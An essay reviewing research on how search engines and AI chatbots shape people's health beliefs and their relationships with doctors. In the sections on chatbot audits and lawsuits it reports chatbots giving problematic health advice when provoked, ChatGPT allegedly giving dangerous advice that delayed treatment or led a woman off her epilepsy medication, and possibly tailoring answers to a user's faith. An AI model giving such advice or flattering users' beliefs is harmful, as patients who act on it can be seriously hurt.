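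Allam and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs and Attitudes*, tried a similar approach with vaccines. In late 2012, 197 online workers spent ten minutes looking up vaccination with their own search terms. One of six groups used ordinary Google. The other five used search engines that returned 0, 4, 6, 8 or 10 results from antivaccination websites in every ten, with the rest from trustworthy medical websites. As the number of antivaccination results rose, people knew less about vaccines, feared side effects more and saw fewer benefits.

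The group with no antivaccination results was less afraid than every other group, including the one that used Google. But fear did not rise steadily with the number of antivaccination results. Compared with the group that had none, the groups with four in ten and ten in ten were more afraid by about the same amount (an effect size of .42 for both). This may be because Allam and colleagues put the antivaccination results at the top of the page, so people with only four of them still saw those four first. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the number of antivaccination results from the effect of their position.

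The same problem affects a finding about what people prefer to read. When antivaccination pages made up 40% of the results, they made up 52% of the pages people opened. People tend to open whatever is at the top, so the order of the results may explain what Allam and colleagues describe as a bias toward such pages.

Most people didn't recognize the antivaccination pages as poor. When they rated pages with a like or dislike button, they liked 83% of the medical pages and 65% of the antivaccination ones. An earlier pilot with 39 students found shifts in the same directions, but only four of its 45 comparisons showed a significant change in attitude, and chance alone would produce about two.

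### How the wording of a query changes the answer

Suppose one person suspects caffeine is harmful and searches for "is caffeine bad for you", while another has no opinion and searches for "effects of caffeine". The word "bad" makes the search engine favor articles about insomnia and a racing heart, while the neutral query is more likely to return articles that also cover benefits. The first person ends up more convinced that caffeine is harmful, without knowing that another query would have found different evidence.

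Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this pattern in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the study closest to the caffeine example, they randomly assigned people to google caffeine's health benefits, its health risks or both. People then rated caffeine's health effects on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers being more positive. The average rating was 5.06 after searching for benefits, 3.51 after risks and 4.43 after both.

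The search results changed people's beliefs, but the wording of the query did not. When another 251 people saw the same results under different supposed queries, their beliefs did not differ. In a separate experiment, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Those who had searched for benefits chose the caffeinated drink more often (52%) than those who had searched for risks (36%).

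These experiments show what happens when people use a one-sided query, but most people don't write one. Raters judged only 25% of people's own caffeine queries to be one-sided. The direction of a query correlated only weakly (.13) with what the person already believed. The correlation was stronger (.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had worded the query to confirm their belief, so people seem to match their queries to their beliefs mostly without meaning to.

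One study measured 751 people's opinions of caffeine before and after a Google search. Among those who wrote their own query, a one-point difference between two people's ratings before the search predicted a .64-point difference afterward. Only .045 points of that later difference, or about 7%, came through the direction of the query. When everyone used the same broad query, the later difference was .55 points. One-sided wording can change beliefs a lot when it occurs, but it explains only a small part of why beliefs survive a search.

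Leung and Urminsky also tested two ways to get people to correct the problem themselves. A second search did not weaken the link between people's first and final beliefs. Asking people before they searched how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs cut the gap between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 points to 0.87.

### When checking a false story makes it more believable

The claim people are trying to check can also slant their search query. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which people in the United States judged whether popular news articles were true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. The table shows how the share of people who rated an article as true changed when the researchers encouraged or required them to search.

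| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3. As in 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. As in 2, COVID-19 articles only | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
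| 5. Searchers compared with non-searchers, with Google results recorded | +10.7 points | +15 points |

Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had rated a false article as false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to false.

Searching mainly made people more inclined to believe the articles they had read, whether true or false. It did not always make them worse at telling the two apart. In the first and fifth experiments, it raised belief in true articles more than in false ones. In the three experiments where people had already given an answer, it raised belief in false articles more.

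The fifth experiment suggests that the harm occurs when searches return unreliable sources. Searchers were more likely than people who did not search to believe false articles when at least a tenth of their Google results came from unreliable news sites, but not when all their results came from very reliable sites. Aslett and colleagues did not assign people to good or bad results, so the two groups of searchers may have differed in other ways.

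Participants' queries help explain why they got different results. About 9% of queries copied the article's headline or web address. Of the queries that did this for a false article, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the queries that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those with the full phrase did. Reliable outlets rarely use such a phrase, so searching for it mostly returns sites that repeat the story, a problem researchers call a data void. A skeptic who searches for the claim's exact wording can land on these sites as easily as a believer can.

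The articles covered news in general, so they are only indirect evidence about treatments. Searching can also reduce belief in false health claims. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos about the pandemic before and after searching the internet, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already found the videos hard to believe before they searched, and reliable websites may already have addressed the videos' claims.

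### Are chatbots more accurate about treatments?

Language models have answered health questions correctly more often than search engines. Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2025), in *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions*, tested four search engines and seven language models on 150 such questions. The search engines answered 50–70% correctly and the models about 80%. Many search results did not address the question, so part of the gap came from unhelpful pages rather than false ones. The study first appeared in July 2024, and developers have since released newer models.

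Adding search results to the smaller models' input improved their accuracy by up to 30%. Web search could therefore correct a chatbot's answer as well as introduce errors. But the models' accuracy also depended on how the researchers worded the prompts.

A model that averages 80% accuracy could still have the same lean toward "yes" that White found in search results. For example, using invented figures, it might be right about 95% of the treatments that work and 65% of those that don't. If the questions were split evenly between the two, it would score 80% overall but often endorse treatments that don't work. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for effective and ineffective treatments.

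The results look worse when researchers try to provoke mistakes. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each for *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026). They designed the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation or harmful advice. Experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

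The headline of one article about the audit, *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, is overstated, because "somewhat problematic" does not mean wrong and ordinary users don't usually try to trick a chatbot. The same article reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI, but chance could explain these differences because each chatbot gave only 50 answers. The companies have also replaced the models they were using in February 2025, so the audit is weak evidence of how often today's chatbots make such mistakes.

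The pattern across topics and questions may last longer than the percentages. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worse on nutrition, stem cells and athletic performance. HealthDay's *AI health advice could do more harm than good study warns* reports that they also gave more inaccurate or misleading answers to open-ended questions than to closed ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to ask "effects of caffeine" rather than "is caffeine bad for you", because an open-ended question can also be loaded. For example, "Which vaccines are the most dangerous?" assumes that some vaccines are dangerous.

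### Can a chatbot broaden a narrow question?

A chatbot's answer may still move users' beliefs in the direction of a one-sided question, even when it adds what the question left out. In one of Leung and Urminsky's studies, 774 people read answers from ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, to one-sided queries about caffeine, gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy. The answers acknowledged the opposing view; the one about caffeine's benefits, for example, also warned about insomnia and a fast heartbeat. People's beliefs still moved in the direction of the query on all four topics.

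The gap in beliefs between people with opposite queries was smaller with ChatGPT than with Google for nuclear energy (.50 against 1.39 standard deviations), about the same for gas prices, and larger for crime rates (.53 against .29). These comparisons are rough because the Google studies used different participants. People also read answers to assigned queries and could not ask follow-up questions. In a real conversation, they could ask about the other side or state an opinion that the model then adapts to.

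An AI search tool can also change the query before it searches. Microsoft's Bing, then running on GPT-4, turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". But it did not do this consistently, and when Leung and Urminsky tested it with queries about caffeine, one-sided queries still led to one-sided beliefs.

Instructions from the developer can have a more reliable effect. Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots on ChatGPT and had 793 people ask one of them how age affects mental abilities. They instructed one chatbot to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced answer with several perspectives. People who used the balanced one had a more positive view of aging afterward (3.98 versus 3.40) and found the answers just as useful and relevant. The study did not test whether that view was more accurate.

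Balance is less helpful when the evidence is mostly on one side. Leung and Urminsky warn that broader results can expose some people to misinformation they would otherwise not see. In the vaccine experiment, for example, people given six trustworthy results and four antivaccination ones were more afraid than people given ten trustworthy results. A chatbot that gave equal space to arguments for and against a vaccine might have a similar effect. It could instead address the side effect the user is worried about, state how often it occurs and compare that with the risk from the disease.

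A trial could randomly assign parents who have doubts about a vaccine to a chatbot that gives both sides equal space, a chatbot that weighs each side by its evidence, a page of links to trustworthy medical sites, or no information. The parents should write their own questions, because prepared ones would remove the effect of wording. Researchers would ask them right away and again several weeks later how common a serious side effect is, and compare their estimates with the known rate. Auditing the chatbots' answers could not replace this trial, because parents could read an accurate answer and still reach a wrong conclusion. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, chatbots often mentioned the right condition to people who then settled on a wrong one.

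## What happens between patients and doctors when patients look things up first?

Many people take what they have read to a doctor, who may confirm it, correct it or take offense. This became common around 2000. *The Patient-Physician Relationship in the Internet Age*, a 2001 commentary, describes doctors' concern that patients would find or misread bad information. It also describes a "leveling effect" in which patients gained access to medical knowledge that only doctors had long held, which might make some doctors defensive. Others feared longer visits and requests for unsuitable drugs and tests. Doctors also hoped that informed patients would ask better questions, share in decisions and use health services more sensibly.

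### What doctors saw in the early years

Murray, Lo and colleagues (2003), in *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care*, surveyed 1,050 US doctors between November 2000 and February 2001. Of these, 85% had seen a patient bring information from the internet to a visit. To reduce memory errors, the researchers asked roughly half the doctors to describe their most recent such visit, and 430 had one to describe.

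Doctors thought that 90% of these patients wanted an opinion on what they had found. Some also wanted a change in medication (31%), a test (26%) or a referral to a specialist (13%). The fear of longer visits had some basis, since 38% of doctors said the information made the visit less efficient and only 16% said it helped. Most doctors saw no damage to their relationship with the patient, though damage was much more common when they felt challenged or thought the request was inappropriate.

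| Doctor's view of the visit | Relationship improved | No difference | Relationship worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Felt the patient was challenging their authority | 24% | 40% | 35% |
| Did not feel challenged | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| Thought the request was inappropriate | 27% | 48% | 25% |
| Did not think so | 43% | 56% | 1% |

Only 17% of doctors felt challenged, but their visits account for about seven in ten of the relationships that got worse. This doesn't prove that feeling challenged made the relationships worse, because a doctor who found a patient irritating for some other reason might well have reported both feeling challenged and a worse relationship.

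Murray and colleagues conclude that doctors seemed to give in to inappropriate requests to save time or avoid upsetting the patient. Their figures support this only weakly. When doctors thought a request was inappropriate, they granted it completely in 4% of cases, partially in 59% and not at all in 37%. Because nearly all the patients wanted an opinion, a doctor who discussed the printout but declined to order a scan could have answered "partially". *Consulting “Dr. Google”*, a more recent Brazilian study, found clearer signs that doctors give in. In it, 65.2% of doctors practiced defensive medicine, which included ordering unnecessary tests to satisfy patients and avoid conflict.

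### Why patients kept quiet about their searches

Tan and Goonawardene reviewed 18 studies, mostly surveys and interviews, in *Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2017). Some patients brought printouts or told the doctor what they had found online. Others asked questions or suggested a diagnosis without naming their source. A third group silently compared the doctor's advice with what they had read. The share of searchers who spoke up ranged from 25% in an Italian survey to 72.5% at a Saudi outpatient clinic.

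The most common reason patients didn't mention what they had looked up was fear that the doctor would feel challenged. Some had met resistance when they raised such information before, and others were embarrassed because they weren't sure they could explain it. Patients found it easier to bring up when the doctor asked or when a family member was in the room.

In a study of 120 US rheumatology patients, both patients and doctors were more satisfied with visits where information the patient had found online came up, even if the patient didn't say where it was from. The doctor's reaction mattered a great deal. In a telephone survey of 3,209 US residents that Murray's team also published in 2003, 49% of the patients who thought their doctor felt threatened were seriously dissatisfied with the visit.

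However, these studies probably overestimate the benefit of telling a doctor about a search. Patients watched how a doctor behaved before deciding whether to mention one, so those who did probably already had more receptive doctors. The existing relationship also affected how patients interpreted the doctor's reaction. In interviews with people in Vienna who had schizophrenia or a related disorder, those who got on well with their doctors mostly saw the reaction as positive, even when it was evasive or openly critical.

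### Searching before going to the emergency department

*Dr Google in the ED* (Cocco, Zordan and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 400 adults at two Melbourne emergency departments in 2017. Of these, 34.8% had looked up the problem that brought them there, making a median of three searches and spending a median of 20 minutes. Of the 196 who regularly searched for health information, about 80% said it helped them understand their doctor and ask better-informed questions, but 40% said it made them worried or anxious. Only 9% had changed a doctor's treatment plan more than rarely because of something they read online.

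According to Cocco and colleagues, searching improved the interaction with the doctor for 77.3% of these patients, but their threshold for improvement was low. The scale has nine statements, each scored from 1 to 5, and any total above the neutral score of 27 counts as an improvement. A patient who agreed with one favorable statement and was neutral on the other eight would score 28. The average was 30.3, which suggests a modest benefit. The researchers did not ask the doctors whether they agreed.

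The study also provides little evidence about people who follow the internet's advice instead of a doctor's, because everyone in it had come to the hospital. Someone who read that chest pain is usually indigestion and stayed home could not have taken part. Murray and colleagues' survey has the same gap, since doctors can only describe the patients they see.

Searching seems to lead to more doctor visits, at least among anxious people. Eichenberg and Schott (2019), in *Use of Web-Based Health Services in Individuals With and Without Symptoms*, surveyed 471 users of German-language health forums. Those with symptoms of hypochondria, a persistent fear of serious illness, were more likely than others to say they had seen a doctor after searching. They also thought themselves more likely to go from one doctor to another, so an extra visit doesn't necessarily mean that they trust the doctor.

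### Preparing for a visit, checking the advice or replacing the doctor

*Physician Perspectives on Internet-Informed Patients*, a systematic review, distinguishes between searching to decide whether an appointment is necessary, searching to prepare for one, and searching afterward to clarify what the doctor said. Some people in the first group will decide they don't need a doctor, so the search replaces the visit.

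Looking things up to prepare for a visit, to check a doctor's advice or to replace a visit should affect trust differently because each gives the doctor a different chance to respond. A patient who prepares for a visit can hear the doctor's view of what they found, so trust should rise or fall with the doctor's reaction. A patient who checks the advice at home has nobody to explain a discrepancy. If the doctor and the online source agree, trust in both should rise, and if they disagree, the patient will probably lose trust in whichever seemed less reliable to begin with.

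When a search replaces the visit, no doctor can correct a wrong answer. Most minor problems clear up on their own, so people may conclude that they didn't need a doctor, even if the search gave bad advice. Over time this could reduce their trust in doctors, even if they never have a bad experience with one. Causation can also run the other way, because people who already distrust doctors or can't afford them have more reason to search instead.

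People use chatbots before, after and instead of seeing a doctor. Among Americans who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, Raynes and Maese found that 59% did so to research on their own before seeing a doctor and 56% after seeing one, so at least 15% did both. In the same survey, 14% skipped a visit because of the AI's answers.

### Do patients tell doctors that they asked a chatbot?

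Patients seem as reluctant to mention chatbots as they were to mention searches. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) surveyed 1,044 Polish adults. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% said they had not told a doctor about it. Among those who had never given up a visit because of AI, the reasons for not telling a doctor included fear of a negative reaction (86.4%) and not wanting to undermine the doctor's authority (74.9%).

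Zocdoc, a medical appointment booking company, commissioned a US survey in February 2026 that found a much lower figure. According to Pennic (2026), in *Zocdoc Report*, 23% of patients had hidden their AI use from a doctor, and another 24% hadn't but would. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since a patient who never thought to mention a chatbot hasn't told the doctor but hasn't hidden anything either. Wójcik and colleagues also recruited mainly through Instagram and did not confirm that the visits took place, so their 82.5% is not a reliable estimate of how many patients don't mention their AI use during an appointment.

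Some patients stay silent out of consideration for the doctor. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) describes an online patient community whose members saw asking AI as a way to save clinicians work. One member advised others to weigh AI answers against the doctor's plan but never to use them to confront the doctor.

Patients who do speak up mostly report a good reception. Of the 524 people in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* who described their doctor's reaction to AI information about symptoms, 58.2% called it collaborative or positive, 24.4% neutral, and 8.4% dismissive or defensive. As in the search studies, people who expected a bad reaction may have said nothing. Doctors may also hide their irritation. Only 2.7% of these patients thought the doctor had been defensive or felt challenged, while 17% of the doctors in Murray and colleagues'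 survey said they had felt that way. The surveys are about 25 years apart, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Doctors are divided on whether AI tools help their relationship with patients. Of the 393 physicians in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, 40.5% agreed that the tools have a positive influence, 29.2% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Health care providers were more receptive in Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*, where nearly four in five wanted patients to tell them about AI use before a visit.

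Patients now bring doctors information they have looked up much more often. In Murray and colleagues' survey, 59% of doctors said that fewer than a fifth of their patients had brought in something from the internet. eMarketer's *More patients are bringing genAI health advice to the doctor's office* describes a March 2026 survey of 355 doctors and nurses by Wolters Kluwer, which sells medical reference tools. In that survey, 60% said patients frequently or very frequently arrive having researched their health with AI. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors*, 56% of clinicians review what patients bring and explain how it compares with the medical evidence, and only 10% listen without looking at it in detail.

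Tanatarova reports that 47% of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey released in October 2026 thought AI would ruin doctor-patient relationships. The survey also asked about AI that schedules appointments and takes notes, so some respondents may have been thinking of a doctor who relies on AI rather than a patient who consults it.

### What happened when a hospital offered patients a chatbot

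Surveys can't separate a chatbot's effect from existing differences between patients who choose to use one and those who don't. *Directional AI Advice* reports a month-long experiment in which researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointment and compared them with other patients of the same doctors. The experiment covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China in 2025. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot.

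The chatbot's advice favored tests over drugs. It added cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. Among patients with access to the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. If access made no difference to patients who didn't use the chatbot, using it cut prescriptions by 27 points and raised testing by 16.

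Patients who looked things up first received fewer drugs and more tests, and total spending did not change, despite early fears that they would ask for more treatment. The researchers attribute the slant toward tests to developers' wish to avoid legal liability, but a careful doctor who couldn't examine the patient might also suggest a test before a drug. It is not clear whether care improved. Doctors often overprescribe antibiotics, but some of the prescriptions these patients did not get may have been appropriate.

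The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input, and hardly at all among those who emphasized their authority. The search studies give good reasons to want receptive doctors, but a chatbot's slant can affect treatment through these same doctors.

The effects on the doctor-patient relationship were mixed. Patients with access were less satisfied, found communication less smooth and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Doctors also thought that patients who had used AI complied less, but found them easier to talk to and clearer in describing their symptoms. The survey samples were small, and several of these estimates are imprecise. Although patients with access were less inclined to follow advice, they bought their medicines and completed their tests about as often as patients without it.

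In the search studies, by contrast, patients mostly said that looking things up had helped or made no difference. But those patients had chosen to search, and many had chosen to tell a doctor who was receptive. The hospital experiment avoids this bias by comparing everyone who had access to the chatbot with everyone who did not. The chatbot may also have created more disagreements by giving patients specific advice. A doctor is more likely to disagree with a chatbot that has advised a particular patient against antibiotics than with a web page about antibiotics in general.

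### Checking the doctor's advice afterward

Chatbot users often ask about what a clinician has already told them. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 42% of chatbot users use them to learn more about a diagnosis they have received, and 39% use them to help understand lab results.

When the chatbot and the doctor disagree, cancer patients seem to side with the doctor. Patients in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* compared chatbot answers with their physicians' explanations, and trusted the chatbot more when the two matched and less when they conflicted. I would expect this of people who already trust their doctor more than the chatbot. Someone who doubts the doctor might side with the chatbot instead, and 21% of the recent users in Raynes and Maese's survey had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them.

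The order in which patients get the chatbot's and the doctor's explanations may also matter. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* describes patients who upload lab results and imaging reports to a chatbot before consulting a physician. The doctor may then have to argue them out of the chatbot's interpretation instead of explaining the result for the first time.

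### When a chatbot replaces the visit

Money is a common reason to ask a chatbot first. HealthDay (2026) reports that 27% of the recent users in Raynes and Maese's survey did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% were unable to pay. Raynes and Maese found that 32% of users in households earning less than $24,000 a year had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. HealthDay also reports that 18% of recent users were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Sixteen percent of recent users had been unable to get access to a provider.

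Raynes and Maese estimate that the 14% of recent users who skipped a visit represent 14 million US adults, which seems too high. The US has roughly 265 million adults, and they report that 25% have used AI for health information. Fourteen percent of that group would be about 9 million people. A total of 14 million would require about 100 million recent users, well over a third of all adults.

Skipping a visit isn't always harmful. In White and Horvitz's survey of Microsoft employees, most people who had made an appointment because of something they read online learned that their worries were unjustified. A chatbot that prevented such appointments would save people time and money. For someone who can't pay for a doctor, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine or no advice at all, so researchers should compare chatbot outcomes with the outcomes of those alternatives. But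 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, and people can't always recognize unsafe advice.

Trust in doctors may influence how people use chatbots as much as it is influenced by them. Zocdoc reports that patients who trusted their doctor were 17% less likely than others to conceal their AI use, and 40% more likely to follow it with an appointment. Zocdoc makes money from appointments, and the survey can't show whether the trust came before the chatbot use. Still, the pattern suggests that the same chatbot could make people more or less likely to see a doctor, depending on how much they trust theirs.

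### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice

Two lawsuits filed in 2026 allege that ChatGPT's advice contributed to serious harm. One is the pulmonary embolism suit mentioned earlier, brought by Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Winters sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22. Besides the delay in treatment, the suit alleges that ChatGPT was practicing medicine without a license and that OpenAI put user engagement and profit ahead of safety. OpenAI says its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals.

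KYMA's *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the plaintiff, Winters, alleges that the medical advice often came with spiritual guidance. If so, the chatbot may have influenced him partly by fitting its answers to his faith.

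In the second case, a patient changed her treatment rather than delaying a visit. Tanatarova reports that the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy filed a wrongful-death suit in October against OpenAI and Altman. The woman died after tapering off her medication, and the family alleges that the AI gave dangerous and inaccurate advice.

In both cases, it is unclear what the person would have done without ChatGPT. Winters might have gone to a doctor sooner, or might have searched the web, found a harmless explanation and waited just as long. Even if the allegations are true, the lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots delay care, because people whom ChatGPT sent to the hospital in time have no reason to sue.

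## Do people trust one written answer more than a list of links?

People tend to trust an answer more when it is written the way a chatbot writes, and less when they know an AI wrote it. In experiments, neither effect depends much on whether the answer is right. This matters because trust protects people only if they trust right answers more than wrong ones.

### How people judged health websites

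*How do consumers search for and appraise health information* (Eysenbach and Köhler, 2002) asked 21 internet users in Heidelberg in 2001 how they decided whether to believe a health website. They said they looked for an official source, a professional design, understandable language and scientific references. Some wanted a photograph of the author, or an email address and a reply when they wrote. One had lost confidence in a decent website about AIDS because it carried banner ads for pornography.

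The researchers then watched 17 people, six of them from the focus groups, look up questions such as whether travelers to Australia need malaria pills. Nobody opened an "about us" page, read a disclaimer, or clicked on the quality seal that some sites displayed. Afterward, the researchers went back through 86 of the answers with 12 of the participants, who could name the website or the organization behind it for only 21% of the answers, and the type of organization for 23%. The sites had disclosed this information, but the participants had not paid attention to it.

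Rank guided them much more. Of their clicks on search results, 71% went to the first five and 97% to the first ten. People may start at the top out of habit, without thinking that the top result is the most credible. But some of the Microsoft employees in White and Horvitz's survey took the order of results as a ranking of how likely each illness was.

This was a small laboratory study, and people with a real illness might check sources more carefully. Ignoring the source also seems to have done little harm. Participants found a page with the answer for 129 of the 136 questions, and Eysenbach and Köhler noticed no gross misinformation, although they did not formally grade the answers.

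### What a chatbot removes and what it adds

A chatbot's confident answer has no named author or competing pages beside it, but it has much of what the Heidelberg users asked for, such as plain language, a tidy layout and replies to questions. These features took some effort to provide on a website, so they were weak evidence about the people behind it. Every chatbot answer has them, so they no longer give readers that evidence.

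When a chatbot gives one answer instead of a list of links, losing the other pages may matter more than losing the author's name. People searching the web rarely checked who wrote a page, but they could still notice when two pages disagreed.

### Rating answers without knowing who wrote them

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, later published in NEJM AI) tested how people judge the text alone. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, a model OpenAI replaced long ago, answer them too. Four doctors judged the AI's answers. The researchers then selected 30 answers from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and ran three experiments with about 100 online participants each.

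In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source. The scores in the table are out of 5, except in the first row.

| | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
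| Found it trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention because of it | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

People trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers, and trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors'. The differences in the last two rows, on willingness to act, could be due to chance. The most worrying result is that people trusted the less accurate AI answers only 0.2 points less than the accurate ones, despite the large difference in accuracy.

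However, the "low accuracy" group included any answer that one doctor marked as accurate and the other three as "maybe", so an answer in that group was not necessarily wrong. The doctors who sorted the answers also apparently knew that an AI had written them. When six other doctors rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the answers that people supposedly trusted too much may therefore have been acceptable.

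The comparison with doctors also gives the AI an advantage. The doctors' answers were forum posts of about 47 words, some of them full of typing errors. Participants found them harder to understand, but a doctor in an appointment can explain a point again. Participants were only imagining themselves as patients, so they faced no consequences for saying they would follow the advice.

### Trust falls when people know that AI wrote the text

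In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues labeled answers at random as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference, but people trusted the accurate AI answers more when the label named a doctor.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found clearer evidence that people trust text less, and are less willing to share it, when they believe AI produced it. In their experiment, 4,927 US adults read text from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Some participants saw the text presented as an AI-generated answer, and others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results.

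This experiment tested fairly directly whether people trust the AI format more, and on average they trusted it less. But it used identical information in both formats, which removed the main advantage of real links, their ability to disagree. Only one of the nine questions, about how often adults need vaccines, asked for medical information. People who often used generative AI trusted it more than others did, so the gap in trust may shrink as more people get used to these tools. But people who already trusted AI may also have chosen to use it more.

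Mendel, Singh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,002 US adults for *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*. According to the summary in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, respondents considered language models less useful and less relevant than search engines for health questions, but also less biased. They may be wrong about bias, since a chatbot's answer can draw on a seller's page without any sign that it does.

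### Stated trust and what people do

In Yun and Bickmore's May 2024 survey, people reported about equal trust in every type of source, from search engines to social media, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 for each. What they said they did with the information varied much more.

| Source | Users | Cross-checked the information | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
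| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Health apps | 54 | 11.3% | 58.5% |
| Voice assistants | 24 | 12.5% | 41.7% |

Yun and Bickmore describe chatbot users as more cautious because fewer of them followed the advice. But few chatbot users checked the advice, which suggests they were less cautious, unless they had already decided to ignore it. The survey had only 63 chatbot users, so the true share who checked the advice could plausibly be from 11% to 30%, and the share who followed it from 36% to 60%. The survey can't show that people treat chatbots differently from forums or social media.

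The gap between chatbots and search engines is larger, but it may partly reflect how often people used each one. Someone who searched fifty times in a year had many more chances to check information or follow advice than someone who asked a chatbot twice. Search engine users also normally compare pages, which chatbot users have to go elsewhere to do. A third of the chatbot users had asked about diet and a third about fitness, and people can easily ignore suggestions on these topics and may see no need to check them.

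People rated every source as equally trustworthy, so their ratings could not have predicted these differences in behavior. For example, a person can say they trust a chatbot but not take a pill it suggests.

### Do people still open the links below an AI summary?

AI Overviews appear where searchers already looked first. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025, covering searches on all subjects. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

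Those records can't show that the summaries caused the difference, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same figures, acknowledges this. Google shows summaries more often for questions, many of which need only a short answer. Agarwal (2026) tested the effect of summaries in a field experiment, using a browser extension that removed them for randomly chosen users. The experiment followed more than 1,000 people for two weeks, according to ProMarket. When a summary appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. The drop in Pew's data, from 15% to 8%, is about 47%, so the summaries probably explain most of it.

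Fewer clicks mean less checking, but they don't necessarily mean more trust, because click records look the same whether a person believed the summary or dismissed it. A person may leave without clicking because the summary answered the question, because it seemed useless or because the matter wasn't important enough to pursue. Search companies call the first case good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes one ranking change that increased clicks while the predicted rate of good abandonment fell, and another that reduced clicks while the predicted rate rose.

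### How accurate are the summaries?

If hardly anyone opens the sources, readers depend on the summary being right. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors wrote scoring criteria for each question. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews, which earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness.

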